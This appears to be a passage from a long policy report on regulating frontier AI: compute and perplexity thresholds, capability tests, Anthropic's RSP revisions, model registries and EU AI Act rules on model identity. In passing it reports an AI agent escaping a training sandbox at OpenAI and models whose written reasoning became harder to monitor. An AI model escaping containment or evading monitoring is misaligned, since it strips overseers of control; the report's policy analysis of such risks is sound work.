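Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would at first greatly reduce the number of models it covers. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10<sup>26</sup>. But the number would soon rise again. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI projects about as many models above 10<sup>26</sup> in early 2027 as it listed above 10<sup>25</sup> in mid-2025.

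The Commission would therefore have to keep changing the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers plan for this from the start, including ways to replace the metric itself if necessary, and SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions. A formula could also adjust the threshold automatically, but this would work much better for a threshold meant to track the frontier than for one meant to track a fixed danger. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to six a year, so over three years a formula would raise the threshold by a factor of 64 to 216. For a fixed danger, Ho's range for g means that the threshold should fall by a factor of 8 to 125,000 over the same period. Nobody could responsibly write a number from that range into law without checking it against tests of what smaller models can do.

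## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Leading AI developers already run tests like these and tie their own safety rules to the results. In a typical policy, the developer describes a dangerous ability, chooses a test as a proxy for it, allows some margin for error, and promises to have a particular safeguard in place once a model crosses the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, catalogues the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Applying these thresholds takes far more judgment than counting training computation.

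### OpenAI's biology threshold, step by step

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the novice could have got anyway, and OpenAI fixes the baseline for this as the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

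The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every model might add only a little to the last one, and none would ever cross the threshold. Google DeepMind takes a similar precaution by leaving generative AI out of its baseline. Meta asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which a company could read as excusing a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals'.

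Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need a substitute task. In one design described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare success rates. If 10% succeeded without the model and 15% with it, the model would have helped, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether five percentage points is "meaningful", because its definition contains no number.

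The margin covers errors in the test. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may decline questions it could have answered. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report that comes with the model). OpenAI would rather overestimate a model than miss a dangerous ability. That is sensible, but it means a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

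Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls during development and cannot release the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The Critical threshold covers more harmful abilities, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

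### Tests that every model passes

A test saturates when models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them. This happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers used for years to compare language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

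Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, explains why scores near the top carry so little information. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−b)</sup>). If the questions match the model's level, a one-unit gain in ability raises its expected score from 50% to 73%. If the questions are three units below its level, the same gain raises the score from 95% to 98%, a difference small enough for a few faulty questions to hide.

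*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that Anthropic uses to put many tests and models on a single scale. Combining tests helps only while some of them are still hard.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily to assess biological weapons risk (Anthropic, 2026). Failing such a test was good evidence that a model posed little risk, but passing one is weak evidence of danger, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

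Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. This is reasonable while the safeguards are practical, but it becomes much harder to keep doing if the next set would stop the company from releasing anything.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a partial remedy. Companies that sign it must define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. This keeps a threshold above the current model, but someone still has to invent a test for it.

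### A danger outside the description

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The escape fits poorly with the dangers OpenAI's framework describes. As of December 2025, the framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In METR's summary, the usual biological and cyber threats involve malicious people using a model to do harm. Here the agent escaped during training, with no customer involved. Tests of hacking skill may well measure what an agent needs to escape, but a company that expects criminals will concentrate on screening their requests. Some other companies'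 frameworks described the danger better. Google DeepMind's covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and xAI's and Naver's covered loss of control.

Part of the mismatch arose because models now do more. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat windows. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, and Anthropic acknowledges that each of these abilities brought new risks.

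### Safeguards that fall behind

Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI reported that this had become harder and less reliable with Astra. According to Martino Lena, it released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. OpenAI also said it would accept no further loss in its ability to monitor reasoning, which in effect set a new threshold at the level its latest model had just reached.

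Other safeguards don't exist yet. RAND, a research organisation, defined a security standard called SL5 for protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that this standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to meet SL5 before training its next model would have to stop or change the promise.

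### Rewriting one's own rules

FDA's sunscreen list stayed the same for decades because it was hard to change. Company safety policies can be too easy to change, because the company that has to follow the rules can also rewrite them. All twelve policies in METR's catalogue provide for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The other four are from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. METR presents updates as a way to use what developers learn about risks and testing, but a company can change its policy immediately unless the policy itself or a law prevents it.

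Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy seven times between September 2023 and May 2026. The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

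Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which it will grade in public. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

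Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, politicians had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. It could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

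Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic's account partly supports the critics. The company says it recognised from the start that a single company would probably find some later safeguards difficult or impossible, and it made the promise anyway. Competition was also foreseeable, and a promise to pause is worth little if the company drops it when pausing gets expensive.

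On the other hand, if one careful company pauses, less careful ones might overtake it. And a company that can't keep a promise does less harm by dropping it openly than by quietly changing what it means.

Anthropic has still slowed down voluntarily since dropping the pledge. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But Anthropic now chooses when to pause and for how long, and nobody outside can hold it to a condition it set in advance.

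### An update or a retreat?

Outsiders can check when a company changed a rule, how much warning it gave and what reasons it offered, but they can't see its motives.

| Sign | Suggests an update | Suggests a retreat | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Long before a model nears the line | Just before a release that the old rule would delay | Before the highest levels, but after models had approached some thresholds |
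| Notice | A draft, with time to comment | Takes effect at once | Took effect on the day of the announcement |
| Comparison of texts | Old and new wording marked up | Old wording hard to find | Old versions online, but no marked-up comparison listed for 3.0 |
| Reasons | New evidence about risks or safeguards | Cost, rivals or politics | Some of each |
| Effect | Equal or better protection by other means | A duty disappears | More reporting, no duty to pause |

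By these signs, Anthropic retreated from its commitment to pause and improved its reporting. It deserves credit for being unusually frank about its reasons, but explaining the change doesn't replace the commitment.

The effect on actual models is the most useful sign, because it doesn't depend on what the company says about itself. Whenever a company changes its policy, someone should apply both the old and new versions to the next model it releases and see whether the answers differ. This comparison requires inside information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could do the comparison.

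Timing is easier to check but also easier to misread. Anthropic's list of versions shows that version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company activated its third level of safeguards. That might be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to read the changes in version 2.2 closely.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

A limit that every leading developer accepted would remove the excuse that rivals are racing ahead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that developers base such a limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for agreed limits.

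To measure perplexity, a developer splits a text into N tokens (words or pieces of words) and records the probability p<sub>i</sub> that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

A lower L means better prediction. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, L would be about 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test text, but doesn't know what they will be. A perplexity limit can therefore be set before anyone has described the danger, which isn't possible with a biology threshold. But because the limit doesn't specify a danger, it doesn't help developers decide which safeguard to build.

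Under Altman and Brockman's plan, developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman gave no figure for that limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

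Perplexity has some real advantages. It has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also registers better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. But a fixed limit might not last long. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a limit 0.03 below the best current model would have lasted 16 months. At the new rate it would last about ten weeks. (OpenAI admits that its test text is small, so the acceleration may be partly an artefact.)

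Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) sets them out.

Kaplan's main objection is that developers measure loss after pretraining on a huge body of text but before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

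The measure is also easy to game, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

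Kaplan's third worry is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, the logarithms in the formula add up to the same total, say −70. The loss is then 0.70 for a model that splits the passage into 100 tokens and 0.56 for one that splits it into 125. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text.

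Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models do, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It may not hold, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

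The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and listed progress outside pretraining as one of the difficulties. Kaplan would track loss, along with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause, and that any company breaking or outlasting the limit could then use them all at once.

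## Model registries and what counts as the same model

Compute thresholds, capability tests and perplexity limits all apply to "a model", so someone has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. This is difficult because developers often change a model without changing its name.

Missing or outdated entries do less harm in a registry that only records models than on an allowlist, which determines which models companies may sell. Errors in a registry leave officials with a poor picture of the market, but nobody loses access to a product. Registries carry a separate risk that buyers may mistake an entry for an approval.

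### What a national registry would record

McKernon and colleagues want developers to file a registry entry before releasing a model. The entry would include the developer's legal name and an emergency contact, the model's size and rough design, the computation and data used in training, the security measures, and the results of any safety tests. It would also state whether the weights are public and how the developer monitors the model after release. The government would keep sensitive parts confidential, since training methods are trade secrets and could help someone else build a dangerous model.

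A model would need a registry entry if it passed any of several thresholds: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training, 10<sup>14</sup> tokens of training data, or 10<sup>12</sup> parameters active at a time. For models trained mainly on dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be enough. McKernon and colleagues set these example values just above the models of early 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to file paperwork for old products. They accept that the values would need continual changes.

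They exclude licensing from the registry mainly because they think it is too early. Licences work in mature industries, where regulators know which precautions reduce the risk. Tests and security standards for AI are still immature, so a licence would force developers to meet requirements with poorly understood effects. It would also slow releases and provoke companies into fighting the registry.

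Registration would not be fully separate from licensing. Under the proposal, releasing an unregistered model to the public would be illegal, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. Registration would therefore be a condition of sale, although any developer who filled in the form truthfully would get an entry. McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they say it could support later measures, including licensing and compulsory off switches. A company that fears licensing therefore has some reason to oppose the registry too. Still, keeping registration and licensing apart seems right for now, because officials can correct a mistaken registry entry much more easily than a mistaken refusal to license a model.

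Registering models just before release can also leave them unregistered during training. The OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox in September 2026 did so during training, when such a registry might have had no entry for it. McKernon and colleagues recognise that models can do harm before release, but they think earlier registration would need far more government staff and produce less reliable entries, since a developer can't report test results for an unfinished model.

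### The EU's list and China's filings

Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It isn't clear that the Commission has done so. Its *General FAQ* explains how a model enters the category but doesn't mention a list. In September 2026, after the incidents with AI agents, the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A public list with version numbers would have provided this information.

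The procedure for entering the category is much clearer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate their total training computation before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the developer must send it to the Commission and explain the calculation. A developer that claims an exception must prove its case and follow the rules in the meantime. The Commission won't accept the argument that good safeguards have made the model safe, because the category depends on the risk that the safeguards are meant to control. If the Commission does exempt a model, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, a useful trigger that most of the lists described so far lack.

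Leaving the category later is harder, because the six-month reassessment applies only to models the Commission itself designated. The guidelines describe no similar route for a model that entered because of its training computation and has since fallen behind the frontier. Under the same guidelines, the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" will change as models improve, so an old model could stop fitting the definition but stay in the category. This would be a fairly harmless exit stall, because it would create extra work for the developer but no extra danger for the public.

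Since 2021, China has had a registry of algorithms that generate new content or could influence public opinion. McKernon and colleagues report that companies must file within ten days of publication. The filing gives the company's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. The registry is therefore a record of algorithms that may already have launched. Generative AI services for the public face a stricter process under rules from 2023, which also require a security assessment. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so this process works much more like an allowlist. The main aim is to control the effect of AI on public opinion, so an accepted filing is weak evidence that a service is safe in other ways, such as not helping people with weapons.

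| | McKernon and colleagues' proposal | EU systemic-risk list | Chinese filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has an entry | Families of models | General-purpose models | Algorithms and public services |
| Condition for entry | Passing a threshold for computation, data, size or dangerous ability | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or a Commission decision | Generating content or being able to influence public opinion |
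| New versions | Full entry if 20% beyond the best in the family, otherwise only a name | The developer's own later versions count as the same model | The provider updates the filing when its details change |
| Removal | The developer marks the model as withdrawn | A successful challenge or reassessment | The provider cancels the filing when the service ends |

### One model, four changes

Suppose a regulator tests a model in January and approves it. Over the next year, a health company fine-tunes the model to answer patients' questions. The developer trains a smaller copy that is cheaper to run, then connects the original to a web browser and lets it run code. In December, the developer replaces the original with a retrained version under the same name without telling anyone.

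Even a small fine-tune can matter a lot. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning cut the share of answers recommending urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The model became much less cautious about acute symptoms, and a regulator who had tested only the original would not have known. The January approval should not carry over until someone has repeated the relevant tests.

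EU law treats fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. If the developer does it, the result is the same model, because the European Commission counts everything the developer does after the start of the main training run as part of one model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's test, an outside company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, although its duties cover only the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the computation test never applies to the original developer.

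The one-third test is easy to calculate but not a good measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports fine-tunes that quickly had a material effect on a model's abilities while using far less than a third of the original computation. The test also gives outsiders the most freedom with the largest models. If the original took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an outsider could use 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> to change it and stay below the threshold. That is 16 times the figure at which the Act presumes that a new model has high-impact capabilities. Few outsiders can afford this much computation today, and the guidelines aren't binding.

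Outsiders often don't know how much computation it took to train the original model. In that case, they use a third of the legal threshold instead, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for any other general-purpose model. So a developer that keeps its training figures secret can make the rule considerably stricter for its customers.

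A smaller copy made by distillation shares none of the original's weights, but it may answer most questions in much the same way. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to decide what counts as one model, and its broad definition suggests that a copy made by the original developer is still the same model. That is too broad for safety purposes, because the copy may retain the original's knowledge without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If the copy is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, it is also easier to steal. But it is likely to be weaker than the original, so a regulator could reasonably ask for fewer tests.

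Connecting the model to a browser doesn't change its weights. The January tests may have shown that the model could describe how to break into a website, but with a browser it can try to do it. The European Commission accepts that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it designates the model as a systemic risk. An approval based on tests without tools should therefore cover only use without tools, much as FDA lists caffeine for use in cola but not in alcoholic drinks.

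The silent update is the most troublesome of the four because customers can't react to a change they don't know about. A hospital that spent months checking the January version may not know it is now using a different one. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists many kinds of change that could affect a high-risk system's compliance with the AI Act, including a new source of data, different alert thresholds and a redesigned procedure for stopping the system. Some of these don't change the weights, so even a customer who could inspect the model file might miss them. A regulator can't stop developers from updating models and shouldn't try, since many updates fix faults. But it could require a new version number and a short note of what changed, which would take little effort.

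### Weights, behaviour or purpose

| Change | Same weights? | Same tested behaviour? | Same declared purpose? | Should approval carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune for patients | No | Unknown until tested | No | Only after new tests |
| Smaller copy | No | Similar at best | Usually | After a shorter set of tests |
| Browser and code | Yes | Not if the test includes the tools | Perhaps | Only for use without the tools |
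| Silent update | No | Unknown to customers | Yes | Only after new tests and notice |

Identifying a model by its weights is the most exact of the three methods. Anyone who has the file can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file does. A customer could use it to see that the December model isn't the one the regulator tested. But the method treats a trivial correction the same as a complete retraining, and it doesn't detect new tools. When the model runs only on the developer's servers, customers also have to trust the developer to report the hash honestly. A similar rule for validated encryption software made users wait for approval of harmless patches.

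Identifying a model by its behaviour comes closer to what regulators care about. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the AI Act doesn't clearly define a model, which leaves the status of some modified models uncertain. It describes a 2025 proposal to treat a modified model as new if its behaviour, measured directly or through a proxy, has changed enough.

Tests sample only a little of what a model does, so matching results before and after an update are poor evidence that rare dangerous behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose an update raises the rate of some dangerous answer from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A test with 500 prompts would still find no dangerous answer about 61% of the time, and the regulator would need around 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Matching results are good evidence about common behaviour, such as recommending urgent care, because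 a few hundred prompts would clearly show a large change.

The AI Act considers both purpose and compliance when deciding whether a changed high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, still counts as the same system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a change legally creates a new system, which needs a new assessment. The Act gives no numerical threshold, so even the steep fall in urgent-care advice would be only evidence for a legal judgment.

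Using purpose to judge whether a model is still the same works reasonably well for a system that does one job, but it is nearly useless for a general-purpose model, whose purpose includes almost anything a customer might ask. This test also gives companies a reason to choose changes based on how they will be classified. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a company using a high-risk system could steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

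Another option is to assess the training recipe. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that when a provider keeps retraining a system, the accuracy it declares should describe the recipe, because one saved version doesn't describe the next. The FDA takes a related approach when it approves a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. Assessing the recipe suits routine retraining but reveals little about the effect of new tools.

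No single definition works for all four changes. A better criterion, used in EU machinery law, is whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. An AI regulator could compare weights to detect a change, then use tests to decide whether it matters. Developers would have to report new tools separately, since regulators couldn't detect them from the weights or the old tests.

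### Approval by likeness

Regulators can avoid repeating a full assessment by asking whether a new product is close enough to an old one. The best-known example is the 510(k) route for American medical devices, in which a company shows the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also use the same technology, or differ only in ways that raise no new kind of safety question, and the company has to show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial.

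Clearing a new device by comparing it with an older one, its predicate, is sensible for a slightly better thermometer, but FDA may have cleared the predicate in the same way. Some of these chains go back to products that were sold before Congress began regulating devices in the 1970s and that nobody had ever reviewed. A maker's recall of a predicate also doesn't by itself stop other companies from relying on it.

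DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, became the standard cautionary example for FDA's 510(k) route. FDA cleared it without a clinical trial, and DePuy later recalled it after too many patients needed a second operation. The case shows how a series of small differences can add up to a product that nobody has tested as a whole. One bad implant doesn't show that the whole route is unsafe, and neither does a raw count of recalls. Most devices that FDA reviews take this route, so they would account for most recalls even if they were no riskier than the rest.

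The same thing could happen in an AI registry. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar models into a family, because a full entry for every variant would be too much work. GPT-3 alone began as eight models, and people now use the name for at least fifty. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the most capable earlier version by 20% in size, computation, training data or a dangerous ability. Suppose each new version is 19% larger than the last. None of them crosses the line, but after four versions the model has doubled in size, and after eight it is four times as large:

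1.19<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.0 and 1.19<sup>8</sup> ≈ 4.0

McKernon and colleagues limit the problem by requiring a new family after two years, but a developer that released a version every quarter could reach the fourfold increase by then. The simplest fix is to compare each version with the last one that had a full entry. The second version in the example would then be 42% above the reference and would need a full entry.

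Under the EU's code of practice, a company that has signed the code can skip some of the work, such as bringing in independent evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Broadly, the new model must not make any new kind of disaster plausible, must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks of dangerous ability, and must have no known differences likely to add risk.

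This is stricter than 510(k) in one respect, because it considers whether the new model is more capable as well as whether it has the same use. It should work well for a smaller copy of an assessed model. It is less reliable for a model near the frontier, where saturated benchmarks and refusals can hide a difference in danger. If every reference model has had its own full assessment, no chain of comparisons can form. A regulator that adopts the idea elsewhere should require this and, if a reference model turns out to be unsafe, should withdraw the shortcut from every model that relied on it.

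### Systems that were there first

Grandfathering raises the identity question again, because existing products stay exempt only while they count as the same product. According to the European Commission, Article 111 of the AI Act applies the high-risk rules to systems on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their providers significantly modify them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply from 31 December 2030 even if they are unmodified. General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

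The 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards weren't finished, which made it hard for companies to prepare. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026.

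The delay makes the cut-off for older systems more important. The Commission's answer still uses 2 August 2026, the original start date for most of these rules. With that cut-off, a hiring system first sold in early 2027 would have to comply once the rules start that December. If the cut-off moved too, companies would have another 16 months to sell hiring systems that could stay exempt. Each postponement would then increase the number of exempt systems as well as delay the rules for the rest.

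Critics object that a private company could keep using an exempt system indefinitely. A bank might keep an old credit-scoring system for ten years while its competitors met the new requirements. The exemption also discourages improvement, since a provider loses the exemption if it significantly modifies an old system. A provider could leave a known bias in place because fixing it would bring the whole system under the Act.

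Some grandfathering is defensible, because customers bought these systems legally and their providers may no longer have the training records that the Act demands. Most software also needs regular changes, which will probably end many of the exemptions. But the exemptions that remain will cover systems that nobody updates, and those are likely to need checking most.

For general-purpose models, the broad definition of "the same model" could stretch the exemption further than lawmakers expected. Suppose a developer released a model in July 2025 and has retrained it several times since without starting a new main training run. On the European Commission's reading, the latest version would seem to be the same model as the first, so the developer would still have until August 2027 to comply, no matter how much more capable the model has become. A rival that began training a new model from scratch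 in September 2025 had to comply as soon as it released that model. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which of their models qualify for the extra time and to document their reasoning.

This advantage ends in August 2027, so it is a smaller problem than the open-ended exemption for private high-risk systems. The Act already gives public authorities a deadline, and lawmakers could do the same for private users. They could also let providers fix safety faults in old systems without losing the exemption before that deadline, so that providers had no legal reason to leave faults unfixed.

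## Self-assessment in AI safety rules

Many AI rules let a company judge the safety of its own product, as American food law does with GRAS ingredients. A food company can choose who assesses an ingredient, keep the finding to itself, and never review it. AI rules mostly require more disclosure, because lawmakers have insisted on some kind of public filing. They do much less to ensure that the judgment is independent or that anyone checks it later.

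### Notice: the EU's exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is normally high-risk if its intended use is on the list in Annex III, which includes hiring, exams, credit scoring and policing. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its own system is an exception because it poses no significant risk of harm. At least one of four conditions has to hold:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
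- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgment;
- it only does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal traits such as how well someone works.

If a company sells recruiters a program that puts every CV into the same layout, the program probably performs a narrow procedural task. If the company adds a score for each applicant, the program is profiling people and loses the exemption. A program that summarizes each CV in three sentences is harder to classify. The company may call this preparatory work, but a summary that leaves out a degree could lose someone an interview. The company decides whether the exemption applies before it starts selling the program,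 and no official has to approve that decision.

So far this is very similar to GRAS. The main difference is that the provider must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Under the Act's 2024 text, the entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, the condition the provider relies on and a short summary of its reasons.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop this registration requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to any authority that asked. But an authority can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists, and FDA has the same problem with unreported ingredients. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement.

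The public database will show which providers have claimed the exemption. A trade union could look up how many hiring tools have claimed it and complain about a doubtful claim. The database won't include the full assessment or any official's opinion of it, and entries for policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see. A company that decides its product falls outside the listed uses doesn't have to register anything, so some of the most self-serving readings of the law won't appear in the database. It will also contain little before December 2027, when the rules for classifying these systems start to apply.

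### Notice: the American states

California, New York and Illinois require notice from the developers of frontier models, which all three states define as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. The report must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

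SB 53 also covers some risks before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

New York requires notice earlier. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership, but does not describe what the model can do.

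### The voluntary federal review

Federal officials may also see a model before release. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and would then release the model to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

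The tests cover only hacking, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at biology could fall outside the review. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't work out for themselves which models should be covered.

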